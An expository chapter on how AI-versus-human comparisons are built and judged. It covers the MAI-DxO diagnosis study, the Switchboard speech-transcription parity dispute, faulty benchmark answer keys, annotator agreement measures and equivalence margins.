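Microsoft again compared an AI system with professionals in a study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system, MAI-DxO, gets a few sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then names a disease. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physicians' score depended on what they were allowed to consult. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that they scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without.

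*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that was the first version of the study, had only the weaker kind of baseline. It used 21 physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They averaged 19.9% accuracy on the 56 most recent cases, and the best scored 41%. The most accurate version of MAI-DxO scored 85.5% on the full set of cases.

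The physicians in the preprint could not use search engines, chatbots or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues reasonably banned these because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. They also wanted to measure the physicians' own ability, without help from an AI system. There was no time limit, but the researchers asked participants to finish as many cases as possible. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

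*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) objected that the study had taken away the textbooks, colleagues and feedback doctors normally rely on, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The *Science* study supports the objection about references. Access to them raised the physicians' score by 14 points, so they solved about eight cases for every five they had solved from memory.

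The machine still led by 47 points, so the ban on references does not explain its advantage over individual generalists. In the Switchboard dispute, by contrast, changing the transcriber was enough to reverse the result. The exact conditions of the human test matter less when the lead is this large, as long as the claim is about the same kind of person as those tested.

But generalists working alone do not usually make the final diagnosis in cases like these. Nori and colleagues say that a primary care physician would refer a puzzling cancer case to a specialist, and they ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams. The question is especially relevant to MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors who debate the case, one of them assigned to challenge the others. The most accurate version runs several such panels and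 combines their answers. The physicians could not consult colleagues, and the *Science* study did not test specialist teams either.

A hospital team would be a demanding standard on this test. The test includes only published cases with a final diagnosis, so somebody eventually solved each one, though perhaps after weeks and with the patient in front of them. This doesn't show how a team would score in the simulation, but it suggests that 36% is far below what medicine as a whole achieved on these patients.

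Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) mentions below the headline that the doctors were not specialists working together. The results support the claim that MAI-DxO names the right disease more than twice as often as a generalist with reference books on very hard cases in a simulation, but not a claim about doctors as a profession.

### Ordinary practice or best effort

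Microsoft measured its transcribers following ordinary working practice, while IBM measured something closer to the best that people can achieve. Either can be a fair baseline, but for different claims.

Ordinary practice is the natural standard for a buyer. A company that replaces its transcription vendor with a machine gives up the vendor's everyday transcripts, not the more careful ones IBM obtained. By IBM's time estimates, three transcribers and a checker spent roughly 150 to 180 hours on 3.7 hours of telephone calls, which hardly any client would pay for. People may also try harder when they know they are being tested, and Microsoft avoided this by slipping the recordings into the normal workload. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than the service it replaces, the customer is better off, even if an exceptional transcriber with much more time could have made fewer still.

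The weakness of this standard is that practice can be poor. A developer that compares its system with a hurried or badly paid workforce can reach "human level" without improving the system. Workers may also be doing a slightly different job from the one tested, as Microsoft's transcribers perhaps were when they left out the murmurs. Practice also varies with the stakes: a court takes more care over a transcript than a firm that wants notes of a sales call, so a result for one vendor is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a court's transcribers.

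Requiring people to give their best effort guards against a weak baseline. It also supports a wider conclusion, because a machine that matches a careful expert will normally beat a hurried one on the same material. A machine that only matches the hurried expert may be far behind the careful one. On CallHome, any system that matched IBM's transcriber would also have beaten Microsoft's transcription vendor, but Microsoft's system beat the vendor and fell far short of IBM's transcriber.

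The drawback is that best effort has no natural end, as Stolcke and Droppo pointed out, so a critic can always demand one more checker. It can also be the wrong comparison for people without access to the best experts. Nori and colleagues suggest that their system might be most useful in remote places with few doctors. For a patient whose only alternative is a single generalist, the 36% is the relevant figure, and a comparison with a teaching hospital's specialists would make the system look like a worse option than it is for them.

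A claim that a machine can replace a particular service needs a baseline from that service, with its usual people, tools and deadlines. A claim that a machine has reached or passed the limit of human ability needs a baseline from selected experts with ample time and help, and a statement of how much of each they had. The 22% that physicians scored without references is not a suitable baseline for either claim, because doctors normally work with references and do better with them.

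Microsoft's 2016 baseline was suitable for a claim about the vendor the company used every week. But "human parity", without further qualification, suggested the limit of human ability, which Microsoft had not measured. The human baseline for the "super-human" result from Karlsruhe in 2020 was the average of Microsoft's figure, which came from a vendor's normal output, and IBM's, which came from the best of three selected experts. No group of transcribers had worked under the conditions that this average was supposed to represent.

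## When the people who label the answers disagree

IBM reported that its best transcriber got 5.1% of the words on Switchboard wrong, meaning that about one word in twenty differed from a reference transcript other people had typed from the same recordings. The scoring software counts every mismatch against the person or machine under test, even when the reference is wrong, so a human error rate partly measures disagreement between people. The second premise of a parity claim is that the reference answers are good enough to score both sides. The Switchboard transcripts were not good enough, and the error they introduced was larger than most of the differences the companies had argued about.

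### How far careful transcribers differ

The figures of 4.1% to 4.5% for disagreement between careful transcripts, and 9.6% between quick ones, come from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which makes transcripts for speech research at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Cieri (2006), *What is Quality?*, the consortium's staff transcribed 36 telephone calls twice, independently, and scored each careful version using the other as the answer key. The work took more than 30 hours of labour for each hour of audio. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010), in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, found that people agree more about planned speech than about spontaneous speech. Cieri reports only 1.3% disagreement on broadcast news.

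If two equally good transcribers disagree on 4% of words and make their mistakes independently, each is wrong on a little over 2% of words, because each is responsible for about half of the differences. ISIP's *Cross-Validation*, a summary of older checks on people who were correcting Switchboard transcripts, gives a similar figure. Each person transcribed the same conversation, and the team then settled on an agreed version. The average error rate measured against that version was about 2%. Neither calculation counts the mistakes that everyone makes, such as mishearing a surname in the same way.

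### Mistakes, conventions and ambiguity

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. One question in BoolQ, the yes/no test in SuperGLUE, asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The accompanying passage calls shower gel "an effective and perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", yet Declerck and colleagues found that the official answer was yes. Transcribers also make mistakes, often by tidying up what they hear. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (Zayats, Tran and colleagues, 2019) compared an earlier version of the Switchboard transcripts with a careful correction of it. One caller had said "she had to be put in nursing home", and the earlier transcriber had added the missing "a".

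Other differences are matters of convention. One person types "gonna" and another types "going to", though both heard the same sound. And some recordings are ambiguous because a caller swallows half a word, and nobody can tell which word it was, however many times they listen.

Outright mistakes seem to account for little of the disagreement between careful transcribers. Zayats and colleagues report that the consortium attributed 95% of the discrepancies to "judgment calls" about contractions, fast or difficult speech, and hesitations or false starts. That category unfortunately combines questions of convention, such as whether to write "gonna", with ambiguity, such as what a caller mumbled. These need different treatment because a rule can settle only the questions of convention.

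Scoring conventions can change an error rate even when the transcripts stay the same. In *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored Microsoft's human and machine transcripts. They could not reproduce the published error rates, because Microsoft had not described in detail how it cleaned up the text. For instance, they treated "don't" as one word, where the earlier scoring had probably counted two. On Switchboard, the machine's rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% and the human rate from 6.2% to 7.0%, so the comparison hardly changed. On CallHome, the machine's rate fell from 13.6% to 12.9% while the human rate rose from 13.3% to 14.0%, so the machine went from doing worse than the humans to doing better. Some of this may be an effect of averaging, since the older Switchboard figures match the averages per speaker that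 Stolcke and Droppo gave and not their overall rates. Even so, a reader could not have told from the word error rates alone which side the cleaning rules favoured.

### Correcting the Switchboard key

The most thorough repair of the test came more than twenty years after NIST issued it. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a professional linguist to check the Switchboard reference transcripts against the audio. The linguist could consult the original transcripts and those of four commercial human transcription services, but no machine's output. Faria and colleagues also changed the scoring rules in stages and recalculated the error rates of several recognisers after each one. The table gives the results for two of these recognisers, the IBM research system from 2021 and Microsoft's commercial service as of early 2022.

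| Scoring (each row adds a change) | IBM research system | Microsoft commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Original key and rules | 4.63% | 8.62% |
| Newer official rule files | 4.39% | 7.95% |
| Linguist's corrected key | 2.72% | 6.08% |
| Contracted and full forms scored as alternatives | 2.63% | 5.79% |
| Hesitations ignored | 2.45% | 5.30% |
| Murmurs such as "uh-huh" ignored | 2.37% | 4.54% |
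| Each side of a call scored as one long stretch | 2.30% | 4.50% |

IBM's system did not change between the first row and the last, yet its error rate halved. The drop of 2.33 points is nearly three times the largest Switchboard difference at issue in 2016 and 2017, the 0.8 points between the two companies' measurements of people. (The gap on CallHome was larger, but Faria and colleagues worked only on Switchboard.)

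The linguist's corrections account for 1.67 of the 2.33 points, and the vast majority of them reversed changes made by a single script. The script, which came with NIST's test set, converted the original transcripts into the format for scoring and rewrote every contraction as separate words. If a caller said "I'm", the answer key had "I am". A recogniser that output "um" instead would then get two errors for one misheard syllable, one for a wrong word and one for a missing word. The scoring software also expanded contractions, so a correct contraction counted as two correct words. The linguist listened to each case and restored the form the caller had used.

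Faria and colleagues also scored the human transcription services against the corrected key. The best two, TranscribeMe's "verbatim" service and Rev.com, had error rates of 4.33% and 4.84%, roughly double the rate of IBM's system. They concluded that IBM's system was clearly more accurate than commercial human transcription.

The comparison was not quite even. IBM's system received the audio already cut into utterances at the places marked in the reference, while the transcribers received whole conversations. Such cuts lowered Google's error rate from 6.42% to 5.09%, the largest improvement among the commercial recognisers. But IBM led TranscribeMe by 2.03 points, so it would probably still have led without them. The transcribers, however, could follow both sides of the call, and the linguist who corrected the reference had seen their work.

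Much of the lead IBM's system had came from words that the human transcribers left out. Of the words each wrote down, IBM's system got 98.1% right, TranscribeMe 97.5% and Rev.com 97.3%. A client who doesn't want every stammer in the transcript would notice a much smaller difference than the gap in overall error rates. Microsoft's commercial service had a lower overall error rate than Rev.com, but only 96.4% of the words it wrote down were correct.

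The result still doesn't answer IBM's own question. The two services represent ordinary paid transcription, and Faria and colleagues did not rescore the transcript by IBM's best transcriber. That person's 5.1% was scored against the old key, so it can't be compared with the machine's 2.30%.

### How a faulty key caps every score

In the earlier example of a 100-question test, a machine matched a faultless expert by repeating the key's mistakes. A machine can also outscore the expert this way. Suppose the key to a 1,000-word recording has 40 words wrong. A flawless transcriber then gets an error rate of 4.0%, and a machine can get a lower one only by repeating some of the key's mistakes.

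Suppose a machine has learned from thousands of hours of transcripts by the team that wrote the key, and has picked up the team's habits. It gets 25 of the 960 correctly keyed words wrong, but repeats the key's mistake on 30 of the other 40.

| | Flawless person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Errors where the key is right (960 words) | 0 | 25 |
| Mismatches where the key is wrong (40 words) | 40 | 10 |
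| Measured error rate | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| True error rate | 0% | 5.5% |

In general, let *k* be the share of words that the key has wrong, *c* the share of those on which the machine copies the mistake, and *u* the share of all words that the machine gets wrong where the key is right. Then

$$\text{measured error} = u + k(1 - c)$$

A flawless person has *u* = 0 and *c* = 0, so they score *k*. The machine beats that person whenever *u* is smaller than *kc*, as in the example, where *u* is 2.5% and *kc* is 3%.

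Faulty labels are most likely to mislead when error rates are low. A few wrong words per hundred in the reference transcripts made little difference to which recogniser was ahead when recognisers got 15% of Switchboard wrong, but at 5% they could account for much of the measured error. They also make progress look slower than it is. With *k* at 4% and no copying, a machine that halves its real error rate from 2% to 1% only lowers its measured rate from 6% to 5%.

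### Wrong answers in current benchmarks

The same thing has happened to tests at the limit of what AI systems can do. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The research group Epoch AI estimated at release that 7% of the problems were faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

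If each of those faults had caused a right answer to count as wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most 58% on the old version. The real ceiling was probably higher, since some people may still reach the intended answer to a badly worded problem. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the new version shows a significant increase in AI systems' mathematical ability, but at least part of that increase presumably came from corrections to the answer key.

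Auditors have begun to use models to find bad items. On a sound question, stronger models give the official answer more often than weaker ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) searched the results of 114 models on seven benchmarks for questions with the opposite pattern. Of the items this method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Some of the bad labels came from mechanical labelling rules, much as on Switchboard. Others were errors that the benchmarks had copied from older datasets along with the questions. Some questions had no single defensible answer.

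Agreement among models is much weaker evidence by itself. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, identified questions on which at least half of the models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Of about 1,000 that went through a further check, the key was wrong in 238 and right in 653; most of the others remained uncertain. Replacing the key with the models' most common answer would have introduced more than twice as many errors as it fixed. Because the audit looked only at questions where models disagreed with the key, the 238 errors can't be read as a general error rate, as the paper warns.

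Another drawback of searching only among answers that models got "wrong" is that it finds faults that lower models' scores but misses those that raise them. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, a paper from November 2026, describes an audit that added checks to SWE-Bench, a test of software repairs, and exposed incorrect repairs that the original had accepted. It also cites a study of database queries in which correcting the questions and answers changed the ranking of the methods.

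An audit can label some items uncertain instead of judging every one right or wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, into verified, revised and uncertain. A developer can then report a score without the uncertain questions, and readers can see how much the result depends on them. Cieri had proposed much the same for speech, with transcribers marking unclear passages so that they could be left out of the scoring. Leaving them out makes the test easier, however, because unclear passages are part of the job.

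### Scoring without a perfect key

Where people still disagree after the mistakes are gone, researchers first need to know by how much. The raw percentage of matching answers can be flattering. Suppose that two moderators each label 10% of comments as insulting. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82% of comments (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, subtracts this chance agreement:

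$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the moderators agree on 90% of comments, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Cieri reports kappas between 0.72 and 0.86 for people who judged whether news stories were about a given topic.

Kappa measures how consistent a group's labels are, but it cannot show that the labels are right, and no particular value marks the point at which a machine may replace the people. A fairer comparison holds out each person in turn, scores both that person and the machine against the others, and averages the results. This way, neither the person nor the machine is scored against labels it helped produce.

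Another remedy is to accept more than one answer. In the consortium's study, scoring a transcript against five independent references instead of one lowered the error rate by 2.3 points. The corrected Switchboard rules do this on a small scale by letting a contraction match either of its forms. But the human and the machine must be scored against the same number of references. A person who wrote one of the five can fairly be scored only against the other four, so the machine should be scored against those four as well.

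Both methods still tend to reduce a split opinion to a single verdict. If six people out of ten find a comment insulting, a majority key records "insulting" and throws away the other four answers. The researcher can keep them by asking the machine for probabilities and measuring how far these are from the human shares:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left| p(a) - q(a) \right|$$

where *p*(*a*) is the share of people who gave answer *a* and *q*(*a*) the probability the machine assigned to it. A machine that is certain the comment is insulting has a distance of 0.4, and one that says 60% has a distance of 0. Under the majority key, both would get full marks.

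### The alternative annotator test

None of these methods determines when a machine is good enough to replace human labellers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three people and between 50 and 100 items labelled by all or most of them.

The researcher sets one person aside, say Anna, and checks on each item whether Anna or the machine is closer to the remaining people. The machine's advantage probability is the share of items on which it is at least as close as Anna. Anna's is the share on which she is at least as close as the machine. Ties count for both, so the two can add up to more than 100%. The machine wins against Anna if a statistical test supports

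$$\rho_{\text{machine}} > \rho_{\text{Anna}} - \varepsilon$$

where *ε* is an allowance for the fact that the machine is cheaper and quicker. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for having run several tests. If the machine wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose that on 100 comments Anna and the machine tie on 80, Anna is closer on 12 and the machine is closer on 8. Counting ties for both, Anna's probability is 0.92 and the machine's is 0.88. With an allowance of 0.15, the machine wins comfortably (*p* ≈ 0.008, before the correction). With an allowance of 0.10, it does not win (*p* ≈ 0.09). Anna is closer to the others than the machine is in both cases. A pass therefore supports the claim that using the machine is a reasonable trade-off, but a developer who described the machine as "as good as our experts" would be leaving out the allowance.

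Calderon and colleagues tested six language models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and technique passed. This count is generous because it allows many attempts per dataset, but the models were from the GPT-4o generation, and current ones would probably do better. A user would need to choose the model and prompt first, then test them on fresh items.

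If most of the annotators share a mistake, the procedure also rewards the machine for repeating it and penalizes it for being right. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a later version for projects in which different people label different items, acknowledges that it cannot detect errors the machine shares with the annotators. It checks whether a panel that includes the machine agrees about as well as a panel of people, for which around 100 items are often enough. The result should always be reported with the level of human agreement, because a machine can pass easily when the people hardly agree with each other.

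### Where experts legitimately differ

Cieri distinguishes between labelling tasks with right and wrong answers, which people can learn, and tasks meant to record how people judge. Deciding whether a caller said "Friday" is a task of the first kind, even if the line is bad, while deciding whether a joke is funny or which of two polite replies is kinder is a task of the second.

*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) shows that errors are hard to count on questions of preference. The study audited HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot replies. One AI model, acting as arbiter, judged 191 labels in the test portion to be wrong. At least two of three arbiters agreed on 118 of them, and all three on only 38. The arbiters differed mainly in how strict they were before overruling a person, so the measured error rate varied fivefold with that strictness. Some of the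 disputed labels were surely careless, but others may have recorded a preference that the arbiters did not share.

On such questions, a machine can predict a group's answers better than any one member does. That ability is useful, but it makes the machine a good representative of the group, and it's odd to call it a better judge than the members are. If the standard is what the group thinks, the best a machine can do is match the group.

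Outside evidence can sometimes settle a disagreement among experts. Two radiologists may differ over a shadow on a scan, but a biopsy can show that one of them was right, and a machine that predicts biopsy results better than either has clearly outperformed them. A test should then take its correct answers from the biopsy rather than the radiologists' vote. No such check exists when two judges would pass different sentences for the same crime. Much professional work falls between these cases. For example, a contract may contain a legally void clause, which is a mistake, and have a cautious tone that one partner likes and another doesn't.

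Sometimes a question has a true answer that nobody has recorded. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) develops a way to estimate how accurately people and machines give such answers, using only imperfect human labels. It concludes that some models had already surpassed people at deciding whether one sentence follows from another and at classifying the sentiment of a text. The first task plausibly has true answers, since logic constrains what follows from a sentence. With sentiment, it is harder to say what would make a lukewarm film review positive if most of its readers took it to be negative.

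## When two error rates count as equal

In the revised figures, Microsoft's 2016 speech recogniser had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for the professional transcribers, a difference of about 21 words in more than two hours of conversation. Xiong and colleagues wrote that the system "edges past the human benchmark". Two scores are hardly ever identical, even with a perfect answer key, which Switchboard did not have, so someone has to decide how large a difference to allow. The third premise of a parity claim is that the scores are close enough to count as equal, and that the numbers of errors that matter are too.

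### How far chance can move a score

The 40 callers on Switchboard are a sample. With 40 other callers, both error rates and the gap between them would have been different.

Stolcke and Droppo published enough detail to estimate by how much. They calculated an error rate for each caller, and these rates averaged 6.1% for the machine and 6.2% for the people. (The averages are slightly higher than the overall rates because every caller counts equally, however little they said.) The rates varied widely between callers, with a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points for the machine and 3.4 for the people. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.65, so callers who were hard for the machine tended to be hard for the people too.

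The correlation makes the comparison more precise. Since both sides transcribed the same callers, some of the luck of drawing easy or difficult ones cancels out. The standard deviation of the difference per caller is

$$s_d = \sqrt{2.8^2 + 3.4^2 - 2(0.65)(2.8)(3.4)} \approx 2.65$$

Dividing this by the square root of 40 gives a standard error of about 0.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors, or roughly 0.8 points, either way. Intervals calculated by this method contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The machine's error rate could therefore have been anywhere from 0.9 points lower than the people's to 0.7 points higher. Measured in words, the machine's lead was 21, with an uncertainty of about 170 in each direction.

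This interval is a rough calculation from rounded figures, not one that Stolcke and Droppo published. It also treats the 40 callers as independent, although they took part in only 20 conversations.

Calculated from the differences between callers, the machine's error rate has a standard error of 0.44 points. Treating each of the 21,400 words as a separate trial would give about 0.16, which is far too low because the errors come in clusters. Someone who mumbles, for example, tends to mumble throughout the call. The whole test is therefore only about as informative as 2,900 independent words.

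### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Stolcke and Droppo note that the human and machine error rates did not differ significantly on three standard tests. A significance test assumes there is no real difference and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is less than 5%, researchers usually call the gap significant. A gap that is not significant is compatible with equal error rates, but it could still reflect a real difference. For example, the Switchboard interval includes both zero and a machine that makes 11% more errors than people.

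A smaller test makes it easier to find no significant difference. With only five callers who varied as much as those on Switchboard, the interval would be about ±3.3 points. A machine with an error rate of 9% would then not differ significantly from people with an error rate of 6%, even though it made 50% more errors. A developer who treated "no significant difference" as parity could therefore claim parity by testing on fewer callers.

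Stolcke and Droppo came close to this mistake themselves. IBM's team had suggested that machines did well on Switchboard because 36 of the 40 callers also appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine's error rate was 7.5% on the other four callers and 5.9% on the familiar ones, while the human transcribers' rates were 7.7% and 6.0%. The transcribers had not trained on any of the callers, so the four were probably just harder to understand. Stolcke and Droppo concluded that the overlap seemed to have no major effect. But four callers are very few, and by the same rough method as before, familiarity could have helped the machine by as much as 2.7 percentage points, more than any of the Switchboard differences the companies argued about.

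The verdict can also depend on which test a researcher picks. When Mansfield and colleagues rescored the same transcripts, two of the tests again found no significant difference, but the third, a sign test, favoured the machine. A sign test counts how often each side made fewer errors on an utterance and ignores how many fewer. A machine that wins many utterances by one word and loses a few by ten can therefore win the sign test without making fewer errors in total. Mansfield and colleagues also used different rules for cleaning up the text, which may have contributed to the result.

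### Equivalence margins and three verdicts

A developer who claims that a machine is as good as people has to prove it. Before the test, the developer and the people who will rely on the result agree on an equivalence margin, the largest difference they consider too small to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the results rule out a larger difference in either direction. A non-inferiority test checks only whether they rule out the possibility that the machine is worse by more than the margin. Medical researchers use both, for example when a new treatment has fewer side effects and only needs to work about as well as the old one. Most buyers of AI systems need only non-inferiority, because they would not mind a better machine.

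Let *d* be the machine's error rate minus the people's, let the confidence interval for *d* run from *L* to *U*, and let *δ* be the margin. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Shown at least as good**, give or take the margin, if *U* < *δ*.
- **Shown worse** if *L* > *δ*.
- **Not settled** in every other case.

The table applies this rule to the speech recognisers of 2016 and 2017, with a margin of one percentage point. The intervals are again rough calculations, and those for IBM assume that its results varied between callers as much as Microsoft's did.

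| Comparison | Difference (points) | Rough interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system and its vendor, Switchboard | −0.1 | −0.9 to 0.7 | At least as good |
| Microsoft's system and its vendor, CallHome | −0.9 | −2.3 to 0.5 | At least as good |
| IBM's system and its best transcriber, Switchboard | 0.4 | −0.4 to 1.2 | Not settled |
| IBM's system and its best transcriber, CallHome | 3.5 | 2.1 to 4.9 | Worse |

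IBM was right about CallHome, but it denied parity on Switchboard because of a difference, 5.5% against 5.1%, that chance could explain. Microsoft's claim about its vendor holds on Switchboard if everyone accepts a margin of one percentage point. With a margin of half a point, both Switchboard comparisons are unsettled.

The second row is the least reliable. Stolcke and Droppo's CallHome averages leave out two people who shared a telephone line with someone more talkative. The machine's error rates on these two were 37.5% and 64.7%, and including them raises its average from 11.8% to nearly 14%.

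None of this supports the phrase "edges past". To narrow the Switchboard interval to ±0.1 points, Microsoft would have needed about 2,700 callers.

The margin should come from the intended use. People on Switchboard speak about 170 words a minute between them, so one percentage point adds 17 errors to the transcript of a ten-minute call. Those errors might not matter to a firm that only wants to search its sales calls, but they would matter to a court. The parties have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards a developer can always find one just wide enough to pass. They should also keep comparing new systems with people. If each new system only has to come within a point of the last one, five replacements could add five points to the error rate without failing a test.

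"Not settled" is a respectable result. It means that the test was too small for the margin and needs more callers before it can support a claim of parity. The same result is more worrying when a developer wants to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

Researchers can check how well such a rule works on tasks where they know the right answers. *AltRA-Test* checked its procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators on 45 combinations of model and prompting technique, using a task where people averaged 94% accuracy. The procedure's only mistake was to reject one of the nine combinations that were at least as accurate as the people. It correctly rejected the other 36, which were less accurate. Models pass too easily when people hardly agree with each other, so the paper recommends using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

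### Repeated runs and small groups of people

A language model may answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, so testers often ask each question several times. More runs help, but only up to a point. With *n* questions and *k* runs of each, the standard error of the average score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_r^2 / k}{n}}$$

Here *σ*²<sub>q</sub> measures how much the model's success rate varies from question to question, and *σ*²<sub>r</sub> measures how much its answers to the same question vary between runs. Extra runs reduce only the contribution from *σ*²<sub>r</sub>.

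Suppose a model always answers half of the questions in some field correctly and gets the others right half the time, so that its true score is 75%. On a test of 100 such questions, one run has a margin of error of ±8.5 points. Ten runs reduce it to ±5.4, but no number of runs can bring it below ±4.9, because the test still samples only 100 questions from the field. Running the model once on 1,000 questions would reduce the margin much more than running it ten times on the same 100.

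The small leads that developers announce can be no larger than the variation in a test's results. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites an estimate that the limited size of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, causes its results to vary by about 1 to 1.5%. A one-point lead on that test is therefore a weak reason to rank a model above another model or above people.

Testing more recordings does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few people. The Switchboard interval accounts for variation among callers but not among transcribers, and professionals other than the vendor's would have produced a different error rate. Saon and colleagues tested three transcribers, whose error rates after checking ranged from 5.1% to 5.6% on Switchboard and from 6.8% to 7.8% on CallHome. With only three people, the 95% interval around their average is wide, about 0.7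 points either way on Switchboard and 1.3 on CallHome. Even these intervals are probably too narrow for professionals in general, because Appen had picked all three for their good work and the same senior colleague corrected all their transcripts.

Researchers who want to make a claim about "professionals" rather than particular transcribers have to include this uncertainty and test more people.

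### What people and machines get wrong

Even when two error rates are equal for practical purposes, the errors may be quite different. Stolcke and Droppo, however, found that the most frequent mistakes in Microsoft's human and machine transcripts mostly involved the same short words. On CallHome, for example, the machine wrote "is" for "was" 12 times and the people 10 times.

The one clear exception was that the machine often mistook hesitations such as "uh" for murmurs of agreement such as "uh-huh". It did this 45 times on CallHome and 29 times on Switchboard, compared with five and four times for the people. The two sound similar, but "uh" signals that the speaker wants to keep talking, while "uh-huh" signals that the other person should. People are very sensitive to this difference, but the recogniser had no model of whose turn it was. It could not make the reverse mistake, because hesitations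 were optional and Microsoft's researchers had deleted every "uh" from its output.

Stolcke and Droppo then turned the comparison into a guessing game at a speech technology conference in New Orleans. Over four days, visitors to the exhibition saw single utterances on a screen, each with the reference transcript, the human version and the machine's, and guessed which version was the human one. They were right 188 times out of 353, or 53%, which is not significantly different from chance.

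The result is interesting but weak. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 58%, so the visitors may have had a slight ability to tell the two apart. The audio did not work, so they could not hear the recordings. They saw only utterances in which the two versions differed and at least one contained an error. They also saw these one at a time, which hides habits a reader would notice over several pages. Even if visitors could not tell whose mistakes they were seeing, that would not show that both sides' mistakes do the same harm.

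Mansfield and colleagues found that the people and the machine made different kinds of error, even though their overall error rates were about the same. This didn't show in lists of frequent errors, because very common words top almost any such list. The team instead compared kinds of error, taking into account how common each class of word was. The people mainly left words out, while the machine was more likely to write a wrong word. The machine omitted 49% fewer words than the people on CallHome and 31% fewer on Switchboard. But on CallHome it was 80% more likely to get a content word wrong (content words, such as nouns and verbs, carry most of the meaning) and about three times as likely to insert one. The people omitted more than 13% of the fillers, murmurs and similar conversational words on CallHome.

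A wrong word will often do more harm than a missing one. If a transcriber leaves out "uh-huh" or the second "I" in "I, I think so", the reader loses nothing. If a machine writes "fifteen" for "fifty", the transcript contains a false statement that looks as reliable as the rest. The machine's wrong words may also have been harder to spot. Mansfield and colleagues used a language model to measure how predictable each error was in its context, compared with what the caller had really said. The wrong words were on average more predictable than the right ones, and this effect was stronger for the machine than for the people. A proofreader without the recording would have little reason to stop at a word that fits the sentence. (The language model resembled the one inside the recogniser, which could account for part of the difference.)

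But omissions can be harmful. The worst word to lose is probably "not", which IBM's best transcriber left out 13 times on CallHome, according to lists Saon and colleagues published. Some of these cases may come from the scoring software, which split contractions such as "don't" into two words.

People do not always omit more words than machines. In IBM's experiment on CallHome, the ten words that the machine omitted most often account for 290 errors, while the best transcriber's top ten account for 135. Skipping small words seems to be a habit of Microsoft's vendor more than of people in general. Machines vary as well. Mansfield and colleagues suspect that the recogniser's balance between added and missing words came from tuning it for the lowest error rate, whereas several current products tested on meetings mostly leave words out. A buyer therefore needs a breakdown of errors for the system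 and the transcribers in question.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

One way to use such a breakdown is to give each kind of error a weight. If *E*<sub>c</sub> is the number of errors of kind *c*, *w*<sub>c</sub> the weight and *N* the number of words, the weighted error rate is

$$W = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c w_c E_c$$

This is the ordinary word error rate when every weight is 1. Suppose a pharmacy wants transcripts of its telephone calls, and people and a machine each make 60 errors in 1,000 words.

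| Kind of error | Weight | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing murmur or filler | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Wrong or missing ordinary word | 1 | 28 | 46 |
| Wrong drug or dose, or a lost "not" | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Errors | – | 60 | 60 |
| Weighted errors | – | 68 | 126 |

Both unweighted error rates are 6%, but under the pharmacy's weights the machine's errors are nearly twice as serious in total. More than two thirds of that difference comes from two extra errors in the most serious class, and another 1,000 words might have reversed the gap in that class. Weighting rare errors heavily makes a score more relevant but much less certain.

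The remedy is to test many more of the words that matter. If a machine makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is at most about 3/*n*. A perfect score on 300 drug names is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 1%, and a pharmacy that wants to rule out one mistake in a thousand needs a perfect score on about 3,000. A general recording will rarely contain so many drug names, so testers have to collect them on purpose, as KeyASRBench did with technical terms.

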